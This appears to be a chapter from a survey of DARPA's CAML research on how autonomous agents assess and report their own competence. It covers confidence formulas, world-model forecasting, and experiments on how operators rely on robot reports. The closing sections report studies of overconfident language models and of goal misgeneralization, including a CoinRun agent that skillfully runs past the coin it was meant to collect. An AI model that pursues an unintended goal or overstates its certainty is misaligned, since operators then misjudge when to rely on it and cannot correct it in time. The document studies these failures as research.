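A SAIL-ON agent had to report how likely it was that the world had changed. It did not have to report how likely it was to succeed at its task, which was the subject of CAML. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) gives an example in which a simulated robot arm has to push a ball to a target, and the system reports "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds."

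A full competence statement has four parts:

- **The task.** Here it is to get the ball to the target within 15 seconds. A 10-second limit would be a different task with a different answer.
- **The conditions.** The 83% applies to one starting position of the arm and ball. For a robot outdoors, the conditions would include weather and lighting, which DARPA (2019) named as causes of changes in competence.
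- **The predicted outcome.** This can be a single probability or a whole distribution, such as how long the push is likely to take.
- **The reasons.** The example gives none. A useful one might be that the ball starts in a place the arm has trouble reaching.

CAML's contractors also had to specify how to check such statements. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists four measures: coverage (whether the system accounts for everything that influences its competence), correctness (whether it correctly represents the effect of each influence), fidelity (whether its predictions are accurate) and reliability (whether it keeps performing at the level it stated). Most published numbers concern fidelity, the easiest of the four to test.

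### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework that divides a machine's confidence into separate factors. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) appeared before DARPA announced CAML. An earlier approach required experts to assign confidence values in advance for every situation the machine might meet. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) presents automatic calculation as the framework's main advance. Israelsen and colleagues give the fullest account and thank DARPA among several funders.

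The running example is a truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck's planner models the job as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states (where the truck and the gang are), the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a numerical reward. In one version, the truck loses 100 points for every step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 on arrival. The planner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns the most points on average.

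| Factor | Question | A reason for low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the system turn the user's wishes into the right task and rewards? | The dispatcher's preferences are unclear |
| Model validity | Does the world model match reality? | The gang moves in ways the model considers unlikely |
| Solver quality | Is the planner good enough for this task? | The planner has time to look only a few moves ahead |
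| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results acceptable, even with a good plan? | Only one road leads to the destination |
| Historical performance | How has the system done on similar tasks? | Past deliveries on these roads failed |

Israelsen and colleagues developed calculations for solver quality and outcome assessment. They discuss possible approaches to the other three, which are harder because they concern the designers' choices more than the planner's output. For alignment, they know of no technique that can check whether the states and rewards cover everything the user cares about.

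### How outcome assessment works

The calculation has five steps:

1. The system simulates the task many times from the current situation, using its own world model and policy.
2. It records the result of each run, z, which could be the total reward.
3. A person sets the required result, z*.
4. The system calculates the upper partial moment (UPM), which is the average amount by which runs exceed z*, counting zero for runs that fall short. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, counting zero for runs that reach z*.
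5. It converts the two averages into a score between −1 and 1:

I_O = (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ) ÷ (UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ)

The number k sets how steeply the score changes, and Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the formula with k = 1. Partial moments come from finance, where analysts use them to judge an investment's possible gains and losses separately.

In an invented example, ten simulated runs earn −40, −20, −10, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points. With a required result of 0, the seven gains total 170, so UPM is 17 when averaged over all ten runs. The three shortfalls total 70, so LPM is 7. The score is (17 − 7) ÷ (17 + 7) = 0.42. The table uses the same ten returns with other requirements.

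| Required result | Runs that reach it | UPM | LPM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 9 | 32 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 7 | 17 | 7 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 6 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 16 | −0.45 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 50 | −1 |

The system's ability is the same in every row, so a score means little to an operator who doesn't know the requirement it is based on. Someone also has to choose that requirement well.

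UPM minus LPM equals the average return minus the requirement, so with k = 1 the score is positive whenever the average return exceeds the requirement. This means the score is also not a probability of success. In the third row, the average return equals the requirement of 10, so the score is zero even though six runs in ten meet the requirement.

Very different risks can produce the same score. One truck might gain 10 points in eight runs out of ten and lose 20 in the other two, while another gains 40 points in two runs and loses 5 in the other eight. With a requirement of 0, both have a UPM of 8, an LPM of 4 and a score of 0.33, although the first succeeds four times as often. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe a version that counts only the runs on each side of the requirement, which would give these trucks 0.6 and −0.6. The counting version seems better for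 any task that either succeeds or fails.

In simulation, the confidence score fell as the task got harder. Israelsen and colleagues ran 1,000 deliveries in each of three road networks, with a requirement of 0 and the best possible policy, so a low score meant that the task was hard. The score was lowest where the truck could not avoid the gang, somewhat higher where it had few routes, and much higher where it had several ways to escape.

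The same score is ambiguous when the policy is poor. When the researchers stopped the planner before it had finished computing a policy for the easiest network, every simulated return was below zero and the score was −1. The forecast was correct, but it would wrongly suggest to a dispatcher that the roads were the problem. The solver-quality factor is meant to distinguish a poor policy from a difficult road network. It compares the planner's simulated rewards with those of a slower, trusted planner on a scale of 0 to 2, where 1 means that the two do equally well. Running the trusted planner before every job would cancel the time saved by using the faster one, so neural networks trained on 341 random road networks predict its results.

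Solver quality can differ sharply between similar jobs, and more search does not always improve it. In a network with 13 intersections, planners that searched 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted one. In a network with 45, only planners that searched 22 or more moves ahead matched it, and those that searched 7 or 10 did very badly. A planner that searched one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that searched 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the planners in this middle range detected enough danger to delay moving, which lost them points.

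### Forecasting with a learned world model

Outcome assessment needs a world model to simulate. The doughnut truck's designers wrote its model by hand, but Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, from Colorado and the Draper Laboratory, trained a neural network to predict entire runs. DARPA funded the work, and Israelsen and colleagues cite it as an answer to CAML's fidelity requirement. The system makes a forecast as follows:

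1. Before any forecast, the researchers record many runs with random actions and train the model on them. Random actions keep the model from depending on one task or policy.
2. The system observes the real starting situation once.
3. A planner chooses an action, and the model predicts what happens next. They alternate until the simulated task ends, without any further observation of the real world.
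4. The system repeats the simulation, for example 100 times.
5. The share of simulated runs that meet the user's criterion becomes the stated probability.

The model is a variational autoencoder that is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory of the run from one step to the next. It adds a random code at each step, and different codes lead to different plausible futures. This suits the ball-pushing task, Pusher, where a slight difference in contact can send the ball one way or another. A model that predicts a single bell curve could put most of its probability in the middle, where the ball rarely goes.

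Acharya and colleagues compared their model with a bell-curve model that has no memory and with a recurrent network that makes a single forecast. They used the Brier score to grade 1,000 forecasts in CartPole, the pole-balancing problem, and 1,000 in Pusher. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and a system that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

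| Test | Recurrent autoencoder | Bell-curve model | Single-forecast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden changes in arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The autoencoder was best in every test. The single-forecast model can output only 0% or 100%, so its Brier score is the share of forecasts it got wrong, which was almost half in noisy CartPole. In Pusher, the autoencoder's probabilities were also closest to the actual success rates, while the bell-curve model's probabilities tended to be near 0% or 100%.

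The comparisons between models are more informative than the scores. If the arm succeeded in 90% of runs, a system that always predicted a 90% chance of success would get a Brier score of 0.09 without using the starting position. A good Brier score therefore does not by itself show that a system can distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

### Finding the conditions behind success and failure

An operator can't learn what to change from a probability alone. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, tried to extract the reasons from records of many runs. Their agent moves around an 8-by-8 grid, collecting up to three fuel pods on its way to a goal while an adversary chases it. They described each situation with 132 features that a person could understand, such as how far the agent was from the goal and whether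 the adversary was closer.

The researchers then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, to predict whether the agent would succeed from its starting position. A second tree predicted the agent's current strategy in successful runs. One of its rules was that the agent heads straight for the goal when the goal is closer than the fuel pod nearest to it. They trained the trees on real runs and, separately, on runs simulated by a learned world model, and tested both versions on the same real runs.

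| Prediction | Training runs | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Real | 87% | 66% |
| Success or failure | Imagined | 86% | 63% |
| Strategy | Real | 78% | 44% |
| Strategy | Imagined | 76% | 38% |

Balanced accuracy gives every category equal weight, however rare it is. If 85% of runs ended the same way, a tree that always predicted that ending would have 85% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. The trees for success and failure had slightly higher balanced accuracy than that. They were probably weakest on the rarer outcome, and if that was failure, they missed the cases that matter most to a supervisor.

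The imagined runs were nearly as useful for prediction, but the two strategy trees ranked the conditions differently, so explanations that predict about equally well can still disagree about what drives the agent. The features in a tree are also only correlated with the result, so changing one may not help. By CAML's measures, the method makes some progress on coverage but does little to establish correctness.

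### Interestingness: looking inside the agent

The Colorado group judged an agent by its simulated results, while researchers at SRI International, another CAML contractor, examined what the agent calculates as it acts. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) used an agent's history to pick out moments that would help people understand its strengths and limits. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) extended the idea to agents built on deep neural networks. Its software gives each moment of a run a set of scores, mostly between −1 and 1.

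| Measure | What it tracks | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The future reward the agent expects | Whether the agent is near its goal or far from it |
| Confidence | How strongly the agent prefers some actions to others | Where it needs guidance or more training |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the expected reward is rising or falling | A sudden setback |
| Incongruity | The gap between expected and actual reward | A situation unlike those in training |
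| Riskiness | How much better the best action is than the alternatives | Moments when one mistake could be costly |
| Stochasticity | How varied the results of an action are | Places where luck matters |

The confidence measure is 1 − 2J, where J is the entropy of the agent's choice, scaled to run from 0 (it always picks the same action) to 1 (it picks all actions equally often). Suppose an agent has four actions and chooses one 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Then J is 0.68 and confidence is −0.36, even though the agent clearly favors one action. If it chose that action 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, confidence would be 0.76.

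Incongruity is the reward just received, plus the value of the new situation, minus the value of the previous one. Suppose the agent expected 10 more points, received 1 and now expects 4. Ignoring the small discount on future rewards, incongruity is −5 before scaling, which means the outcome was worse than the agent had learned to expect.

In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio use these scores to describe an agent's competence in two ways. They group runs with similar scores, which can reveal conditions that make the agent behave differently. They also use SHAP, a method that divides credit for a prediction among its inputs, to estimate which parts of the task caused an unusual score. In the 2023 work, Sequeira and Gervasio tried this on agents for Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), the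 Atari game Breakout and a combat task in StarCraft II. The groups revealed different challenges within a single task that an overall success rate would have hidden.

These measures can help people decide what to examine, but they don't estimate the agent's chance of success. "Confidence" here means decisiveness, and training can make an agent decisive about a bad action. The DreamerV2 agent that kept avoiding lava after the lava became harmless may well have been highly confident. Incongruity wouldn't have revealed the error either, because what the agent expected kept happening.

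### BAE Systems' MindfuL

Under its CAML contract, BAE Systems built software called MindfuL with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) announced that the company had delivered the software to DARPA as its first milestone. A BAE scientist told Aviation Today (2020) that MindfuL estimates the conditions that affect a learning system's performance and the strategies the system uses, and predicts a competency score. The software could also detect, at a basic level, an environment outside the system's training.

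MindfuL compares the current environment with stored records of past ones. Defence Online gives two sample statements. In one, a system has navigated obstacles 1,000 times in sunny, dry places with over 99 percent accuracy. In the other, it has done so only 100 times in rain with 80 percent accuracy, and MindfuL recommends manual override. These figures are illustrations, not test results. The public descriptions are company statements, so they can show what the software is meant to do but not how accurate it is.

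Even so, the design has an advantage over simulation, because a record of real attempts doesn't depend on a world model being right. Its weakness is that someone, or some algorithm, has to decide which conditions count as similar, such as whether light drizzle at dusk belongs with the rainy runs or the dry ones. There may also be no record for conditions the system has never encountered. A simulation will produce an estimate for those conditions, though it may be wrong.

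### When the world model is wrong

Running more simulations makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct errors in the model. Suppose the doughnut truck's model gives it an 80% chance of a safe delivery, but the gang has bought faster motorcycles and the true chance is 40%. With 100 simulated runs, the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, but the estimate is still about 40 points too high.

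Most of the evidence for the machine's confidence comes from its own model of the task, so an error in that model affects both the plan and the assessment of the plan. Israelsen and colleagues compare this problem to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate their ability. They conclude that a system can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. This is a serious limit on CAML's aim, because people most need a warning in new conditions, where the model is least reliable.

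In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) separate two kinds of uncertainty in an agent's forecasts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as random noise in a robot arm's movements, and more data won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they train several models on the same data and measure how much the models' forecasts differ.

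| Pusher test | Uncertainty from chance (bits) | Uncertainty from the model (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noisy actions | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

An operator who saw only the last column would send the arm into unfamiliar conditions before noisy ones. The third column is a reason for caution, because the models disagree most about the unfamiliar conditions. The table doesn't give the arm's actual success rate, so it can't show that the 84.3% forecast was wrong. It does show that a system can predict likely success where its model is least certain, so a competence statement should include both the predicted success rate and the level of disagreement among the models.

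### Including the model's error in the forecast

In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) built the model's uncertainty into the forecast. They trained a group of models, subtracted a randomly chosen model's forecast from what happened, and trained an autoencoder on the errors. A final forecast is one model's prediction plus a simulated error. Without the subtraction, a system can count uncertainty from its own limited knowledge twice, because it also treats that uncertainty as randomness in the world.

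They tested the method on 250 Pusher scenarios and 250 scenarios in which a simulated drone with a hidden payload had to reach a target in time. The table gives Brier scores. "Single autoencoder" refers to the type of model used in their earlier study.

| Test | New method | Single autoencoder | Bell-curve model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, more training data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, one-tenth of the data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
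| Drone, more training data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, less training data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The new method scored best in every comparison, but its score for the drone with less data is barely better than always forecasting 50%. The single autoencoder's results are more worrying, because it had scored 0.119 in the earlier test of Pusher with noisy actions but did worse here than a constant 50%. The tests define success differently and differ in other details, so the scores aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that a model that forecasts well in one version of a task may forecast poorly in another.

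The experiment also doesn't test novelty. The researchers limited the model's knowledge by giving it less data about the same world, and several models trained on that world can all share a false assumption. If their training data never included a faster gang, their predictions may agree and all be wrong.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest using the other factors to check the forecast. If the model-validity factor is low, an operator should distrust a high outcome score. One way to calculate that factor is to measure how well the model explains records of real runs, but the truck has no such records before its first delivery in a new city. If another truck has already been there, its historical performance could help reveal a change that this truck's model doesn't cover, such as the gang starting to wait in ambush to save fuel instead of giving chase.

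### Revising the estimate during the task

A system can also compare its forecast with reality during a task. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) use a test of surprise to decide when a robot should make a new estimate. Before starting, the robot simulates the task, stores a forecast for every time step and reports its confidence. At each step, it compares what it observes with the stored forecast. If the observation is too surprising, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state and reports a new confidence.

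The surprise index is the total probability of everything the model considered less likely than what happened, so a low number means a big surprise. As an invented example, suppose the model gives a 60% probability of seeing no craters, 23% of seeing one, 10% of two, 5% of three and 2% of four. If the robot sees two craters, the index is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. If it sees three, the index is 0.02, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.05 and triggers a new estimate. Even with a correct model, the robot would see three or four craters 7% of the time, so false alarms are common. A false alarm here only uses some computing time, whereas one before the novelty in a SAIL-ON trial meant failure.

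Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot delivering supplies across a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could disable the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot either chose one of three destinations at random, chose the one with the highest initial confidence, or kept checking and could switch destination. It attempted 100 deliveries under each condition.

When the obstacles stayed put, the initial and revised estimates worked equally well, and both beat random choice. In the other test, the researchers moved the obstacles at step 10 without telling the robot. It then made significantly more deliveries when it revised its estimates than when it kept the initial ones or chose at random. In another experiment, with one fixed destination, confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished. The rise matters because a system that only lowers its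 confidence will eventually leave people doing work it could do itself.

The experiment covered a fairly easy kind of error, in which the robot's model had the correct rules for how craters and dust affect movement and only its map was out of date. Once the robot saw the new obstacles, simulating again with the same rules gave a better answer. But if dust began to push the robot further off course than the model predicted, the number of dust zones in view would still match the forecast. The test would detect no surprise, and a new estimate would repeat the mistake.

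Monitoring the robot's position as well could reveal that kind of change, but the estimate would stay wrong until something corrected the model. A planning agent such as Hydra can correct its model for the quantities its designers listed, so an engineer could have the system repair its model before it estimates its competence again. Any error in the repair would carry over to the new estimate, as it would have when Hydra mistook the effect of enemy jets for longer-range missiles.

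## Whether competence statements helped people decide when to rely on a machine

An operator with an accurate estimate of a machine's competence can still make a poor decision by misreading or ignoring it. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) describes a four-stage cycle in which the robot assesses its own proficiency, the robot communicates it, the person forms an understanding of it, and the robot assesses the person's intentions and values. CAML's evaluation did not measure how people perceived a machine's statements, so most of the evidence on people's understanding comes from academic experiments.

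These experiments measured different outcomes. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to use the machine. Reliance is appropriate if the person uses the machine when it is likely to do better than the alternative, and doesn't use it otherwise. An operator could trust a robot more after an experiment and still give it the wrong jobs. Joint performance is how well the person and the machine do together.

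### From an estimate to a statement

Suppose a robot has to carry medicine across a disaster site within 10 minutes. It simulates the trip 100 times. It gets across in 80 runs, but only 55 of those meet the deadline. A good statement would be:

> There is a 55% chance of delivering the medicine within 10 minutes and an 80% chance of delivering it at all. Rubble near the start causes most delays. This assessment is based on this morning's map.

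A misleading one would be:

> Very good confidence in reaching the far side.

Both statements come from the same simulations, but the second describes an easier outcome than the one the medical team needs. An operator who took the second statement as approval for the mission would miss the deadline almost half the time.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) makes a reasonable case for expressing confidence in words, arguing that people rarely ask a chatbot for a confidence score and that hedges such as "probably" suit ordinary conversation better. But one operator might take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%, so a number seems safer when someone has to compare two robots or weigh a known downside.

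The right time for a competence statement depends on the decision it is meant to inform. A statement before the task helps the operator decide whether to send the robot, and one during the task helps them decide whether to take over. A statement after the task can only help with later decisions.

An explanation is most useful if the operator can act on it. An operator who knows about the rubble can clear it or choose another route. Knowing the map's age also helps the operator recognize when the percentages no longer apply.

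### An experiment with accurate and random reports

In *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) studied how a robot's report affects the person supervising it. A companion paper, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), gives the full design and statistics. The researchers recruited 155 people aged 23 to 77 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

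Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long and 7 wide. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored. When the robot was driving itself, debris could push it into a neighboring square. The task failed if the robot entered a crater. At any point, the participant could drive by hand, switch to automatic control or abort.

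Every participant did some tasks with a report of the robot's confidence and some without. The report was a sentence on the screen, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." The confidence label had five levels, from "very bad" to "very good". One group got accurate reports based on 100 simulated runs, and another got random labels. The robot either drove well or drove erratically because it chose a random action about half the time. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of report or robot they had.

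In the table, Cramér's V measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, and Cohen's d gives a difference in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Task outcomes | Trust in the robot's reliability | Trust in its capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driving vs. erratic driving | Fewer failures (V = 0.35) | Higher (d = 1.0) | Higher (d = 1.13) |
| Accurate reports vs. no reports | Fewer failures (V = 0.22) | No significant change (p = 0.25) | No significant change (p = 0.06) |

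Joint performance improved with accurate reports, but probably by less than the table suggests. The published test statistic, 19.8 over 904 tasks, implies a Cramér's V of about 0.15 instead of 0.22. The test also treats every task as independent, although each person did about eight. Participants aborted more often when they had a report, so part of the drop in failures probably came from aborting hard tasks. Aborting can still be a good decision, because under the study's bonus scheme participants lost 3 points for an abort and 5 for a failure.

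Trust hardly changed. The companion paper's tests don't support the increase in trust that the abstract of *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* lists among its results, though the project's page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under the same 155-person study. Converted into standard deviations, the two increases in trust are roughly 0.05 and 0.1, compared with more than 1 for better driving. People seem to have based their trust on how the robot drove. Conlon and colleagues also suggest that participants may not have counted self-assessment as part of performance, which the questionnaire asked about.

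Reliance on the robot changed a great deal depending on the report. The researchers measured reliance as the robot's moves minus the person's moves, divided by the total, so 20 moves by the robot and 10 by the person would give 0.33. Participants did much more of the driving themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" report than after a "good" or "very good" one. Some still used automatic control after the worst reports, though much less often.

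However, participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so their reliance on the robot was appropriate only when the report was right. Participants given random reports sometimes took over on an easy route and let the robot drive on a dangerous one. Their trust in the reports is understandable, since they saw only a few and had no record of how accurate earlier ones had been.

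The companion paper's test of task outcomes also leaves out the random reports. It shows that accurate reports were better than no reports, but not how much of the benefit came from their accuracy, since any warning might have made people more careful.

The bonus scheme also shows why a label may not be enough to decide whether to let the robot drive. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost 0.1 for every manual move. If manual driving were certain to succeed, a 20-move trip would earn 3 points, so automatic control would be better only if its chance of success was above 60%. For a 30-move trip, the break-even point would be 40%. The instructions explained "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. A participant who took that as a 50% chance of success should have let the robot drive on the longer trip but not on the shorter one.

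### Approving or canceling a delivery

In another experiment summarized by Israelsen and colleagues, 255 Mechanical Turk participants supervised the doughnut truck. Each participant saw a map with the truck, its destination and the motorcycle gang, and either approved the delivery or canceled it. Participants received a reward for approving a successful delivery, a light penalty for canceling, and a heavy penalty for approving a delivery that ended in capture. They saw a report on the likely outcome, a report on the quality of the truck's planner, both or neither.

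The group with both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. The second report may have helped because a forecast of a good outcome means less if the planner behind it is poor. Participants could not drive the truck themselves, so this result is more direct evidence about the decision to rely on the truck than the navigation results are.

Trust was only slightly higher in the group with both reports. Israelsen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reasonable calibration, since the task was difficult and participants would have been wrong to trust the truck blindly. This is plausible, but an average can't establish it. Calibrated participants would trust the truck more on easy maps and less on hard ones, and an average doesn't show whether they did. One would also expect a small overall increase if most people barely noticed the reports.

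### Reports that change during the task

In both experiments, the robot reported its competence before the task and never revised the report. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, which a DARPA contract partly funded, tests a robot that updates its report when events differ from its forecast. It uses the surprise test that Conlon and colleagues had tried in simulated deliveries, but with a detailed simulator and a real ground robot.

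In one simulated test, the robot entered an area that slowed it and made its movements less predictable, then reached a wall that wasn't on its map. Its confidence should have dropped after about 20 seconds and fallen almost to zero after about 40. With the trigger for reassessment at its least sensitive setting, the robot never revised its first, confident report. More sensitive settings produced more accurate reports but used much more computing time. Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds on average, whereas each new assessment took 46 seconds because the robot had to simulate the rest of the trip ten times.

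A delay that long could make the robot miss its own deadline. The simulation study avoided the problem by counting only driving time toward its 60-second limit. The researchers suggest that the right sensitivity depends on the job. A Mars rover could tolerate frequent reassessment, while a food delivery robot might use a higher threshold to avoid needless stops.

The researchers then ran ten demonstrations with the real robot, each time putting a cardboard box in its path. The robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box remotely and returned control to the robot, which then reported "very good confidence" and reached the goal.

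The only supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the system works but not whether it helps an ordinary operator. A supervisor could probably also have noticed the problem without a competence statement, because the robot by design couldn't drive around obstacles and the screen showed its position. Israelsen and colleagues cite this work among studies of human participants, although the paper itself calls for full human-subject studies.

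*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study in which 21 people did other tasks while working with a live robot that updated its predictions. This is a better test of whether reports save attention, but the project's page gives no results.

The labels also changed meaning between the experiments. In 2022, "very good" started at 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the demonstrations, it started at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.5 on the older scale. A robot rated "good" under the first scheme could be rated "very good" under the second, and an operator who used both systems couldn't tell from the labels that the threshold had changed.

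### Over-reliance on confidence reports from language models

Much of the more recent evidence from research on language models is discouraging. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that models answering in English are less accurate when they express certainty. Readers who judge answers by their wording would then rely most on the less accurate ones.

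Better information about uncertainty doesn't always help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on where to mark uncertainty in a model's answer. Marking individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the model more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking relations within the answer, or the answer as a whole, made people less confident in their own final answers.

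The relation markings also led people to click on fewer links and do fewer web searches. People said they relied more on the AI with the markings, although they didn't agree with it more often. They seem to have treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking. A robot's supervisor could make the same mistake by watching the confidence panel instead of the camera.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people got an explanation of an AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Which of these they got made no significant difference to their confidence in their decisions or to how much they said they relied on the AI. High certainty from the AI raised people's confidence by about 0.25 points on a 7-point scale, while correct advice raised it by only about 0.14 points compared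 with incorrect advice.

Other research is more positive. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction and accuracy. The robot experiments also found that people and robots performed better together. One possible reason for the difference is that a robot's report concerned a single decision, such as whether to take over, whereas someone reading an answer with highlighted words still has to work out what to do about them.

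*Signals, Evidence, and Context* reviews several remedies that designers have tried. "Cognitive forcing" makes people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. It may reduce over-reliance, but it takes effort, which is a serious drawback for an operator with little time. Access to sources can help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust even when the sources barely support the claim. Explanations can likewise increase reliance without improving the decisions that people and machines make together.

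*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* proposes linking levels of confidence to different levels of supervision. A "fair" report, for example, could mean that the supervisor should watch more closely without taking over. This seems promising because it gives the label a practical meaning, but the researchers haven't tested it. An even simpler remedy in the navigation experiment would have been to show participants how often the robot's past reports had been right, so that random reports would soon have lost their influence.

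### CAML's results outside the laboratory

Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported that each CAML contractor would demonstrate its system on a platform it provided before the planned demonstrations on military platforms. DARPA's program page still describes CAML's abilities in the future tense and doesn't report how operators responded to the finished systems.

Contractors mostly describe research and prototypes. Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* describes a project with the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin on a robot that navigates outdoors. In one experiment, the company says, the software identified the strategies a trained agent had learned just by observing its behavior. The company expects people's trust to grow as the system explains its competence, though the navigation experiment gives some reason to doubt that it will.

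The research did move to more realistic machines. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) found that their method could detect changes in an uncrewed aircraft's ability to achieve critical mission outcomes. They also discuss how to communicate these changes to operators.

There is no well-known public example of a military unit routinely using CAML's competence statements, though the Pentagon can adopt research without announcing it. It is also hard to establish how much CAML contributed directly to the evidence from human experiments. The companion paper on the 155-person experiment lists no DARPA funding, even though the experiment tested the kind of statement that CAML set out to produce.

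## Whether handling novelty keeps a system's goals intact

A system can keep all of its skills in new conditions but use them for something other than the task its designers intended. Competence statements and SAIL-ON's scores are both much less useful when this happens.

### What alignment researchers ask for

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. When conditions change, alignment researchers want a system to notice the change, avoid irreversible harm, seek help when unsure, and keep pursuing what its designers intended.

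*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presents part of this request as questions about an imagined cleaning robot. One is how to ensure that the robot recognizes an environment unlike the one it trained in and behaves well there, which the paper calls robustness to distributional shift. Another is how to ensure that the robot doesn't try something with very bad consequences while exploring, which the paper calls safe exploration. The researchers worried particularly about silent mistakes, which nobody notices at the time. They also listed scalable oversight, the problem of keeping a system safe when people have only limited means of checking its behavior against what they want.

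SAIL-ON addressed robustness to distributional shift almost directly. It did much less to address safe exploration, because an agent that ruined one game started the next.

Keeping the intended goal became a separate research topic a few years later. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that behaved well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), researchers had discussed the problem informally since at least 2016 and first explicitly distinguished losing a skill from losing a goal in 2019.

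### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues produced the first experimental examples of goal misgeneralization. The best known is in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The software generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right end, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

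The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still crossed the levels skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points, so the agent could have learned either one, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The success rate alone can hide this fault, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent with a proposed fix got the coin in 65.42% of the levels. Its margin over the baseline was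 nearly three times the standard agent's, but it was still far from reliable.

Langosco and colleagues therefore looked at where the agent ended up as well as its score. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in capability, while one that misses the coin but reaches the end of the level is still capable but has pursued the wrong goal.

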